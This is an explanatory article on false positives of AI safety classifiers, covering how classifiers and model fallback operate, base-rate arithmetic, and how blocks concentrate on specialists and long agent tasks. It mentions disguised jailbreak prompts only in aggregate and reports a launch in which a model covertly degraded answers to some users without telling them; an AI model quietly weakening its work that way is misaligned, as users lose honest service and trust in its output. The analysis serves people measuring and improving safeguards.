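# False positives of AI safety classifiers at production scale

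## What is a safety classifier, and what counts as a false positive?

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores requests to an AI chat model, or the model's answers, for prohibited content and can block them. Some classifiers are separate models, while others read the chat model's internal signals. AI developers use them because a chat model's own training does not reliably stop it from answering dangerous requests that users have disguised. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports a test of a Claude model on several thousand disguised versions of ten questions about chemical weapons. The model refused 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with classifiers. Such classifiers also block harmless requests. A false positive is a harmless request or answer that a classifier flags.

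Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, builds most of its classifiers by further training smaller language models for this one task. Its researchers first write a classifier constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language on what users may and may not obtain. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model then writes many requests and answers of both kinds, and the classifier learns from these to tell allowed content from forbidden content. To reduce false positives, the researchers add ordinary, harmless queries written by contractors to the training data.

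### The path of one request

On 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" The question triggered a switch to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A request like this can fail at several points.

In the 2025 design, an input classifier reads the prompt first and gives it a score. If the score is above a set threshold, the classifier flags the prompt. On Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and web search results, so material that the user never typed can cause a block.

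If the prompt passes, the chat model begins to write, and an output classifier reads the answer as it appears. At every token (a word or a piece of one), the classifier produces a score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. Once a score exceeds the threshold, the system cuts the answer off. One stray high score is therefore enough to end a harmless answer of several hundred tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of neighbouring tokens so that only a sustained run of high scores ends the answer.

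The system also replaces the two separate classifiers with "exchange classifiers", which evaluate the answer together with its prompt. First, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum over the chat model's internal activations and takes almost no compute, scores every exchange. If that score is high enough, a second classifier that takes more compute also scores the exchange, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether it is flagged. Over a month of live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or five in 10,000. Users don't notice when the second stage overrules the probe, so the probe can have a low threshold for passing exchanges on.

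The response to a flag depends on the product. The simplest is a refusal. In the Claude apps, Fable 5 by default uses fallback, where a less capable model answers the flagged request. The app notifies the user of the switch, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back, so one false positive can affect many later questions. Developers who use Claude through its API have to set up fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers without it receive a response marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it, either before any output or partway through an answer. The open classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attaches a policy category and a confidence score to its verdict, so an operator can block a high-confidence flag for cyber-abuse and send a low-confidence one about regulated advice to a stronger classifier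 or a human reviewer.

The same question can also trigger a fallback on one model but not on another from the same company. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Claude Opus 5 never falls back to another model for biology questions, whereas the more capable Opus 5.5 does so for dual-use requests, those that could serve beneficial or harmful ends, in areas such as virology and toxicology. A false-positive rate therefore applies only to a specific classifier, model and threshold.

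### Refusals by the model and blocks by the classifier

The chat model can also refuse a request, because its developer has trained it to decline certain things. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists trained refusal and classifiers as separate defences, and OpenAI combines trained refusals, system-level classifiers and analysis of past traffic. Users often cannot tell which defence blocked a request. Anthropic deliberately blocks a range of probably harmless requests, which it calls its "safety margin", and acknowledges that users experience this as the model refusing reasonable requests.

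A fallback notice shows that a classifier intervened, and so does the programming interface. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier's block carries a special marker in the interface, while a refusal by the chat model arrives as ordinary text. The marked response is still technically a success, so a developer who monitors only error messages will miss it.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can come from a classifier or from the chat model itself, and anyone who measures it by reading answers will count the two together. To isolate what classifiers add, a researcher has to run the same model with and without them. Sharma and colleagues did this on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. Their often-quoted figure of 0.38% is the increase in the refusal rate, in percentage points, when classifiers were added, so it leaves out whatever the chat model was already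 refusing. A developer can reduce a classifier's refusals by changing its threshold, without touching the chat model, but a chat model that refuses too much needs different training or instructions.

### Four outcomes and the rates they yield

A classifier that either flags an item or lets it pass can produce two kinds of correct result and two kinds of error. The invented counts below are for a test set of 1,000 requests, including 100 harmful ones that the testers added deliberately.

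| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 99 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 891 (true negatives) | 901 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 9 out of 900, or 1%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that it flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Each rate is calculated from a single column, so neither depends on how many harmful items the testers chose to include. The prevalence, or base rate, does depend on that number, because it is the harmful share of all traffic, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

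Two other rates use both columns. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, here 99 out of 1,000, or 9.9%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 90 out of 99, or about 91%. The other 9% of flags are mistakes. People often confuse this figure with the FPR, which is the share of harmless requests that get flagged and is only 1% here.

### Why a refusal rate on live traffic is not an FPR

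In a test set, someone has already labeled each request as harmful or not. Live traffic has no labels, so a developer who counts flags gets only the right-hand column of the table (99 flagged, 901 let through). Those totals don't separate the 90 from the 9, so a published "refusal rate on production traffic" is only a flag rate.

The rates are linked by a simple identity:

flag rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

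With the counts above, this gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099. On live traffic, the developer knows the flag rate but not the share of traffic that is misuse, the fraction of misuse the classifier catches, or the FPR. The flag rate still limits how high the FPR can be, since the FPR is highest when every flag is wrong. If misuse is rare, that limit is very close to the flag rate itself.

How far the FPR falls below the flag rate depends on the case, and developers have used the two terms loosely. Sharma and colleagues wrote of a "substantial false-positive rate" when an early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. That was a flag rate, but the difference hardly matters there, because nobody thinks that close to 44% of Claude's users were seeking weapons. The difference matters more at a flag rate of 0.05%, or five flags per 10,000 requests. If three of those 10,000 requests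 are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of harmful requests, an average of 2.7 flags are correct and the FPR is about 0.023%, less than half the flag rate. If none of the requests are harmful, all five flags are wrong and the FPR is the full 0.05%. The published 0.05% is consistent with either case, and Cunningham and colleagues do call it a flag rate. They measured it in a shadow deployment, in which the classifier runs on live traffic and its decisions are recorded but not enforced. Anthropic's announcement of that system described the earlier 0.38% figure as an increase in refusals "on harmless queries", but the paper behind that figure reports only a random sample of conversations, with no labelling of them.

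Measuring a true FPR requires items known to be harmless. Sharma and colleagues also ran their classifiers on chemistry questions from GPQA and MMLU, two public sets of exam-style problems, where it is safe to count every flag as a false positive. This gives a true FPR, but only for exam questions, which are not much like what people usually ask a chatbot.

Another option is to use a second automated system to supply the labels. In October 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reported on a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering, without blocking anything. On Fable 5, the monitor caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more resource-intensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported FPR of 1%. The 78% measures agreement between two classifiers,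 so when the monitor repeats the stronger classifier's mistake, the mistake is counted as correct.

### A misapplied rule and a rule that is too broad

Even with a fully labelled sample, people could still disagree about what counts as a false positive, because a reviewer can judge a request against the developer's written rule or against the danger the rule is meant to prevent.

Sharma and colleagues' constitution for chemical weapons lists "explaining high-school chemistry" among the permitted topics. If a classifier trained on it blocks a pupil's question about acids and bases, it has misapplied its rule, and the block is a mistake by either standard. By contrast, Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A classifier that blocks "What is protein?" under such a rule is working as intended,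 and the block is an error only in the sense that the answer could not have helped anyone do harm.

From outside, it is hard to tell whether a classifier misfired or blocked a question by design. By the time the journalist's article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the protein question normally, about two months before Anthropic announced a narrower biology rule. The classifier may have misfired on the first day, or Anthropic may have already made a small exception. In a single post, Anthropic defines false positives as cases where a classifier fires on "out-of-scope content" and also applies the term to the biology questions it had blocked by design.

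The choice of standard can change a measured rate by a factor of ten. Suppose 90 of the 900 harmless requests in the table are school biology questions, and the developer adopts a rule against all biology. The classifier follows the rule perfectly and flags all 90, along with the 9 non-biology requests it already flagged by mistake. If requests are labeled by the rule, the biology questions no longer count as permitted, and the FPR is 9 out of 810, or about 1.1%. If they are labeled by whether they are actually dangerous, the FPR is 99 out of 900, or 11%. A developer who draws the test labels from the same constitution as the training data will measure only the lower figure.

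Something like this may explain two statements on Anthropic's help page for Fable 5. The page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it also says that a large fraction of dual-use biology queries will fall back, and it advises against using the model for professional biology research. The statements are easy to reconcile if Anthropic scores its classifier against the rule, because a drug designer's blocked request would then count as a correct flag. However, the developer guide refers to low "volumes" of false positives, and a low volume could instead reflect how few people ask about biology.

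Danger is the harder standard to apply, because the same dual-use question can come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to spread the disease. It is still the standard that matters to the person whose request is blocked, and Anthropic asks users to report both blocks that seem unrelated to any restricted area and blocks that keep stopping legitimate work within one. Better training data can fix a misapplied rule, but the developer has to rewrite a rule that is too broad. From here on, "false positive" means any harmless request or answer that a classifier flags, whatever the cause, and "misapplied rule" or "broad rule" identifies the cause where it affects a figure or a remedy.

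## How many people does a small false-positive rate block?

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.38% blocks 3,800 of every million harmless queries, and one with a rate of 0.05% blocks 500. Anthropic's researchers reported both rates for Claude's live traffic. The rates may include some correct flags, so these counts are upper estimates.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that about 700 million users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or a million every 34 seconds. If all of these were harmless, a classifier with an FPR of 0.05% would block 9 million a week, and one with an FPR of 0.38% would block about 68 million. These figures only illustrate scale. The rates come from another company's classifiers, which cover different topics at different thresholds, so they are little help in estimating how many messages OpenAI blocks.

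An actual count requires both a product's traffic volume and its flag rate. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it gave the share of sessions that trigger the safeguards but not the number of sessions, so readers could not work out how many people the safeguards affected.

### From blocked queries to blocked users

Suppose a classifier has an FPR of p. A harmless query then gets through with probability 1 − p. If every query carries the same risk, independently of the others, n queries all get through with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one block is

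1 − (1 − p)^n

| Harmless queries sent | Chance of a block at 0.05% | Chance of a block at 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 98% |
| 2,400 | 70% | 99.99% |

Someone who sends 200 queries a month is a fairly active user, since the average in the ChatGPT count is about 110. A false-positive rate of 0.05% blocks roughly one in ten such users at least once a month, and a rate of 0.38% blocks more than half.

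Over a year of 2,400 queries, even the lower rate gives most of these users at least one block. The classifiers then differ mainly in how often they block each user, which averages 1.2 times a year at 0.05% and about nine times at 0.38%. A developer who counts how many people have ever been blocked will therefore see a smaller improvement than one who counts blocks per user.

### Why the blocks fall on fewer people

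The formula assumes every user faces the same risk of a block, but the risk depends heavily on what a person asks about. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology student could expect to lose access to it for most biology questions, while someone drafting contracts might go months without a block.

If 1,000 users each send 200 harmless queries a month and the average FPR is 0.05%, 100 of their 200,000 queries are blocked. If the risk is the same for everyone, about 95 people are blocked at least once, and hardly anyone is blocked more than twice. If instead 20 of the users work in a field the classifier is especially sensitive to and receive 80 of the 100 blocks, their FPR is 2% and each is blocked four times a month on average. The other 980 users share the remaining 20 blocks, at a rate of about 0.01%. In this case, only about 39 people are blocked at all, including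 nearly all 20 specialists.

The average FPR is 0.05% in both cases, but in the second case the rate is 0.01% for most users and 2% for the specialists. If the number of blocks is fixed and users are equally active, uneven risk means that fewer people are blocked, but each is blocked more often on average. The 9 million weekly blocks in the ChatGPT illustration would affect nearly 9 million people if the risk were uniform, but only 900,000 if each affected person were blocked ten times.

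The Fable 5 launch gives some idea of how concentrated the effects can be. At first, the model weakened its answers to requests for help with building frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, adds that the affected traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations accounted for 0.1% of all traffic, the limits would have affected about 30% of their requests, a thousand times the average. They were probably heavier users than most, but if they sent ten times as much traffic as a typical organisation, the share would still be about 3%.

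The 0.03% estimate includes both correct and mistaken interventions. It applies only to the hidden limits, which Anthropic soon replaced with visible fallbacks. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards have to be more robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be targeted more narrowly. The visible version therefore probably affects more than 0.03% of traffic.

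Blocks can also cluster on a single account. One Fable 5 user reported a flag on the first turn of almost every session (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). If every session carried an independent 5% risk, the chance of ten flagged sessions in a row would be about one in ten trillion, so something particular to that account is a far better explanation than bad luck. One possibility is text that the app loaded into every new conversation, since Fable 5's checks also cover stored memories and files.

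A single conversation can also produce several flags. Earlier messages stay in the model's input, so a passage that triggers the classifier once may trigger it again on the next turn. A user who rephrases a blocked question and is flagged again increases the number of flags but not the number of people affected.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test that used harmless exam questions, warns that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change even if the model doesn't. A rate measured in one week therefore can't reliably predict a user's chance of being blocked over a year.

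### Queries, conversations and sessions

The false-positive rate also depends on whether the developer counts queries, conversations or users. If a classifier wrongly flags one query in a 50-query conversation, the rate is 2% per query but 100% per conversation. Rates per conversation are therefore usually higher than rates per query, and the share of users blocked at least once in a month can be higher still.

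In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure came from early data and includes correct flags. If the true share is close to 5% and the risk is independent across sessions, a person with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of triggering the safeguards at least once that month. If some people trigger them much more often than others, the share of people affected would be lower.

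Some press reports gave a figure that looks a hundred times smaller. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which is based on a Fast Company article, attributes to Anthropic a fallback rate of about 0.05% of queries. If each query triggers a fallback independently of the others, the two figures agree for sessions of about 103 queries, because 1 − 0.9995^103 is about 5%.

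Even if flags are not independent, the two rates set a minimum average session length, because every flagged session contains at least one flagged query. If 5% of sessions and 0.05% of queries were flagged, the average session must have contained at least 100 queries, and more if flagged sessions tended to contain several flags. Ordinary chats are far shorter, although a programming session in which the model takes many small steps could reach that length. Anthropic's wording is also consistent with a lower session rate. If only 1% of sessions were flagged, an average of 20 queries would be enough.

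More importantly, the 0.05% may not describe Fable 5 at all. Anthropic's launch announcement contains no rate per query. The company may have given one to Fast Company, but the number could also be a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues had already reported a flag rate of exactly 0.05% for an earlier system, which did not have Fable 5's broad restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, and a reporter could have attached that figure to the new model. Someone could also have written 5% as 0.05 and then added a percent sign. Unless Anthropic states the figure and explains what it counts, 0.05% is not a safe estimate of Fable 5's rate, and the session figure is the better one to use.

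AI Catalog, a website that summarises AI news, gives a much higher figure, citing the technology outlet The Decoder for the claim that Fable 5's filters block roughly 9% of all requests. This is hard to reconcile with the session figure. If fewer than 5% of sessions contained all the blocks, those sessions would need to average at least 1.8 times as many requests as sessions overall, even if every request in them were blocked. The difference could arise because the 9% includes every request that the weaker model answered after a switch, not only the one that triggered it, or because the figure comes from a test set rather than ordinary use. AI Catalog's summary does not make clear how the 9% was measured, and the figure deserves little weight.

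The comparison between 0.38% and 0.05% also depends on the unit. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations for the higher figure, while Cunningham and colleagues counted exchanges for the lower one. If 0.38% is the rate per conversation and conversations average five exchanges, the rate per exchange is only about 0.08%, and part of the apparent improvement between the two systems comes from the change of unit. A user who sends 200 queries in a month would then have a 14% chance of being blocked, compared with the 53% in the table.

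### When one flag interrupts hours of work

When a classifier wrongly flags a chat, the user usually loses one answer and the time it takes to rephrase the question. The loss can be much greater with an agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself and repeatedly uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The model receives new material at every step, and the classifier may flag any of it.

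Suppose a task takes 500 calls to the model. If each call has an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag during the task is 22%. At 0.38% per call, it is 85%. For 95% of such tasks to finish without a flag, the rate would have to be about 0.01% per call. A classifier that chat users rarely notice can therefore be a regular nuisance to people who run agents.

What happens after a flag depends on how the user reaches the model. Over the API, an agent that runs overnight without a fallback may stop after an hour, and its owner may not find out until morning. In some Claude interfaces, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), fallback is automatic and the user cannot turn it off. A weaker model then continues the task, even though the user may have chosen Fable 5 because the task was long and difficult. Either outcome would add one to a count of flags,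 the same as a blocked question about homework.

Benchmark results suggest that flags are much more common in some agent tasks than the session average implies. Hyrax reports that the classifier intervened in 20.9% of trials in one of Anthropic's own benchmark runs, but the number comes from another website's analysis, so it is weak evidence by itself. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* charts fallback rates on several benchmarks and shows a rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a coding test. A low uniform rate could hardly produce that result by chance, since at 0.05% per call, a task would need more than 9,000 calls to have even a 99% chance of a flag. Something in the ProgramBench tasks must resemble what the classifiers are meant to detect, so flags cluster in certain kinds of programming work as well as among people in certain fields.

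Benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much the flags reduce performance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The blogger maintains that the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, which would make the flags false positives. Leaving aside random variation between runs, a gap that large means the classifiers intervened in at least 5% of the tasks. The true share is probably higher, because a weaker model takes over the flagged tasks and can still complete some of them.

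When Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 after a suspension of almost three weeks, it had a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The launch figure of less than 5% of sessions predates the change, so it may be too low for people who used Fable 5 to write software that summer.

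## Why can most flags be wrong when the classifier is accurate?

Suppose a chatbot receives ten million requests, and 100 of them are for help with a weapon. A classifier with a TPR of 95% catches 95 of the 100. If its FPR is 0.05%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of its 5,095 flags are correct, a precision of 1.9%, yet the classifier handled 99.95% of all requests correctly.

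Overall accuracy is not very informative here because almost all the requests are harmless. A program that never flagged anything would miss all 100 dangerous requests and still be right 99.999% of the time, a higher accuracy than the classifier's.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns this count into a general formula. Let π be the prevalence, t the TPR and f the FPR. Harmful requests make up a share π of all traffic and the classifier flags a share t of them, so correct flags are πt of all traffic. Harmless requests make up 1 − π and the classifier flags a share f of them, so false positives are (1 − π)f. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

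precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If a share π of requests is harmful, and the classifier flags a share t of harmful requests and a share f of harmless ones, it produces (1 − π)f / (πt) false positives for each correct flag. With π at 1 in 100,000, t at 95% and f at 0.05%, that is about 53. If f is 0.38% instead, it is about 400, and only 0.25% of flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, f must equal πt / (1 − π). With the same π and t, that is about 0.00095%, or one false positive in every 105,000 harmless requests.

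Lowering the FPR would improve precision much more than catching more of the misuse. A classifier that caught all 100 dangerous requests would add five correct flags to the 5,095, raising precision from 1.9% to 2.0%. Halving the FPR would remove 2,500 false positives and raise precision to 3.7%.

A flag raises the chance that a request is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 54, or 1.9%. The flag is strong evidence of harm, but the request is still probably harmless because harmful requests are so rare.

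### How much depends on prevalence

The same classifier gives very different results where misuse is more common. The table keeps the TPR at 95% throughout.

| Prevalence | Precision at an FPR of 0.05% | Precision at an FPR of 0.38% | FPR at which half the flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% | 0.25% | 0.00095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 2.4% | 0.0095% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 66% | 20% | 0.095% |

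At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a false positive rate of 0.05% gives about two correct flags for every false positive, compared with 53 false positives for every correct flag before. At a rate of 0.38%, there are still four false positives for every correct flag.

For the same reason, precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision on live traffic. In the first section's invented test set, 10% of requests were harmful and precision was 91%. If 1 in 100,000 requests were harmful, with the same TPR of 90% and FPR of 1%, precision would be 0.09%, or about 1,100 false positives for each correct flag.

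Researchers have found this problem in several kinds of detector built on language models. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that check bibliographies for invented references. If 2% of references are bad, about 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flags are genuine ones flagged by mistake. According to the paper, a benchmark's ranking of the tools holds at any prevalence, because it depends on the ratio of true positive rate to false positive rate. A benchmark can therefore identify the best tool even when most of that tool's flags would be wrong in use.

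*PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a prevalence of 8%, far higher than in the cases above, and requires monitors to catch at least 75% of malicious queries with at least 70% precision. None of the models passed. A monitor that caught exactly 75% would have needed an FPR of at most about 2.8%.

The FPR also changes with the traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would rank a random attack above a random non-attack about 88% of the time. With the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% at a prevalence of 2%, and 0.4% at a prevalence of 0.1%. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harder ones. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be about 12% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and about 4% if all of them were hard.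 A developer who moves a classifier from general chat to a product for laboratories could see a similar drop in precision even if the rate of misuse stayed the same.

Researchers often treat an FPR of 1% as strict. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that, at that rate, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40% of unsafe items when it answered directly and only 13.8% when it reasoned first. If 1 in 100,000 items were unsafe, even the classifier that caught 40% would produce 2,500 false positives for each correct flag. For half the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to be more than a thousand times lower.

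### The same problem in computer security

The base-rate fallacy means judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to software that monitors networks for break-ins. His opening example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

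Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000 records. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% would have a precision of 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, even catching every intrusion would give a precision of only about 2%. He concluded that such systems are limited mainly by how well they suppress false alarms, and much less by how well they recognise attacks.

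When he compared this requirement with published tests, several detectors had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close. He suspected that one set of favourable results was too optimistic because the harmless traffic in the test resembled the training traffic. A safety classifier would have the same problem if its developer tested it on harmless questions much like its training data.

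Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed the prevalence and that the result depends on the unit of analysis, since an intrusion can touch one record or many. His claim about usefulness also depends on a human operator. He assumed that a security officer would stop trusting the system once half its alarms were false, based on studies of power stations and factories, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. A classifier that blocks chatbot requests automatically has no such operator. Its false alarms affect users instead, and none of them sees the overall precision.

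Later writers on intrusion detection mostly accept the arithmetic but disagree about how to respond. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports far more false positives than expected in a trial of a detector for malicious commands, but still prefers extra false alarms, which analysts can sift, to missed attacks. That advice works for a monitoring team but not for a classifier that cuts off an answer before anyone can look at it. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should examine false positives as closely as correct detections. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* rejects both acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring signals, which makes the system useless. It studies how long an operator should wait before responding.

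### What a flag rate can and cannot settle

The flag rate is the sum of πt and (1 − π)f, and neither part can be larger than the whole. This gives two limits:

f ≤ flag rate / (1 − π)

π ≤ flag rate / t

Besides the limit on the FPR described earlier, the flag rate also limits how common misuse can be. The system of Cunningham and colleagues flags 0.05% of Claude's traffic. If it catches 95% of harmful exchanges, at most 1 exchange in 1,900 can be harmful, which rules out the prevalence of 1 in 1,000 in the bottom row of the table above for that traffic. However, the TPR on real misuse is uncertain, and if it were only 50%, as many as 1 exchange in 1,000 could be harmful.

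Precision, the share of flags that are right, is πt divided by the flag rate, where π is the prevalence of harmful exchanges and t is the true positive rate (TPR). At a flag rate of 0.05% and a TPR of 95%, most flags are right only if more than about 1 exchange in 3,800 is harmful. If the prevalence is 1 in 100,000, about 98% of the flags are wrong. The same flag rate can therefore occur whether most flags are right or wrong.

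A developer can estimate a classifier's precision by having people read a sample of flagged exchanges. If 20 of 1,000 flags are correct, precision is about 2%. If the classifier flags 0.05% of traffic, it is therefore catching misuse in about 0.001% of traffic, and its false positive rate is about 0.049%. Misses are much harder to find. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 5% of those, reviewers would have to read about two million unflagged requests to expect to find one miss.

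### How common are harmful requests?

Some of the most detailed published estimates of rare events in chatbot traffic are about users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both the share of weekly active users and the share of messages that involve distress.

| Possible signs of | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
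| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

The unit matters as much for prevalence as it does for the FPR. Suppose a classifier for signs of psychosis has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.05% per message. At the per-message prevalence of 0.01%, its precision is 16%. Someone who mistakenly used the weekly prevalence among users would get 57%.

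OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the numbers significantly, and that its estimates may change materially. It explains in a footnote that because unsafe conversations are rare, it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of them, as with tests for rare diseases. False positives can also distort prevalence estimates. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.05% will flag about 0.06% of messages, so treating the flag rate as the prevalence would overstate the prevalence sixfold.

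These estimates do not cover requests for help with weapons. Serious attempts to build a weapon capable of mass casualties are presumably rarer than messages about suicide, so their prevalence would be well below 1 in 2,000. At a prevalence of 1 in 2,000, a classifier with an FPR of 0.05% would have a precision of 49%, so most of its flags would be wrong for anything rarer. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption chosen to show the effect.

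Counts of enforcement actions don't show how common violations are. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases of possible violence to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't give the total number of users or conversations. The company had typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The annual rate of referrals therefore rose more than 25-fold, and violent intent among users is unlikely to have grown that much. OpenAI says it strengthened its protocols after a mass shooting by a user it had not reported, so most of the increase probably comes from a lower threshold for referral.

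Prevalence also depends on what counts as harmful. Suppose 1% of requests are biology questions, and a developer chooses to block all of them. Only 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous, and every dangerous request is a biology question. If the classifier flags 95% of biology questions (its TPR) and 0.05% of other requests (its FPR), its precision under the developer's rule is 95%. If only dangerous requests count as harmful, the precision of the same flags is about 0.1%. The developer could truthfully report 95% precision even though nearly every blocked user had asked a harmless question.

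### When low precision matters

How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the second stage clears more than 99% of what the first stage passes on. The first stage therefore has extremely low precision, but this doesn't harm users.

If each flag blocks one answer, a precision of 1.9% means about 53 blocked answers for each harmful request stopped. That could be reasonable when the harmful request is a real attempt to make a chemical weapon, but excessive when the answer is in any textbook. Developers weigh misses against wrong blocks when they set the classifier's threshold.

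A ban is more serious than a single flag. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that the company uses classifiers for detection and enforcement, and that it takes action against whole accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations among the reasons for a ban. Waiting for a second flag can help a lot, but only if the errors are independent. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is malicious, each user sends two requests, and both of a malicious user's requests are harmful. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, a user with two flags has about a 97% chance of being malicious. If biologists have the same share of malicious users but their harmless requests have a false positive rate of 2%, a biologist with two flags has only about a 2% chance of being malicious. A rule that bans people after repeated flags would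 therefore be fair to most users, but most of the biologists it banned would be innocent.

Appeals give a limited view of how often bans are wrong. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans were about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher than 0.4%, because some wrongly banned people never appeal, and well below 11%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Neither figure measures the precision of a safety classifier, since Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons such as an unsupported location. The rise in bans from 1.45 million in the previous half-year also suggests that the total does not track dangerous requests.

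Precision matters most when a flag leads to a report to the authorities. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that reviews such reports and sends them to law enforcement. At a precision of 1.9%, about 124,000 of them would have been mistaken. Much of this reporting can rely on hash matching, which compares uploads with fingerprints of known abuse images and is more exact than a classifier. Hash matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic made in the same period, while a machine-learning classifier that looks for new material produced 2,018.

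No database of known cases can show whether a flag for violence is correct, so people have to judge. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, because automated systems can miss intent or nuance. Review helps, but the low base rate means reviewers still see far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If they wrongly upheld 2% of the 5,000 false positives in the opening example, they would penalise 100 harmless requests, more than the 95 harmful ones the classifier had caught.

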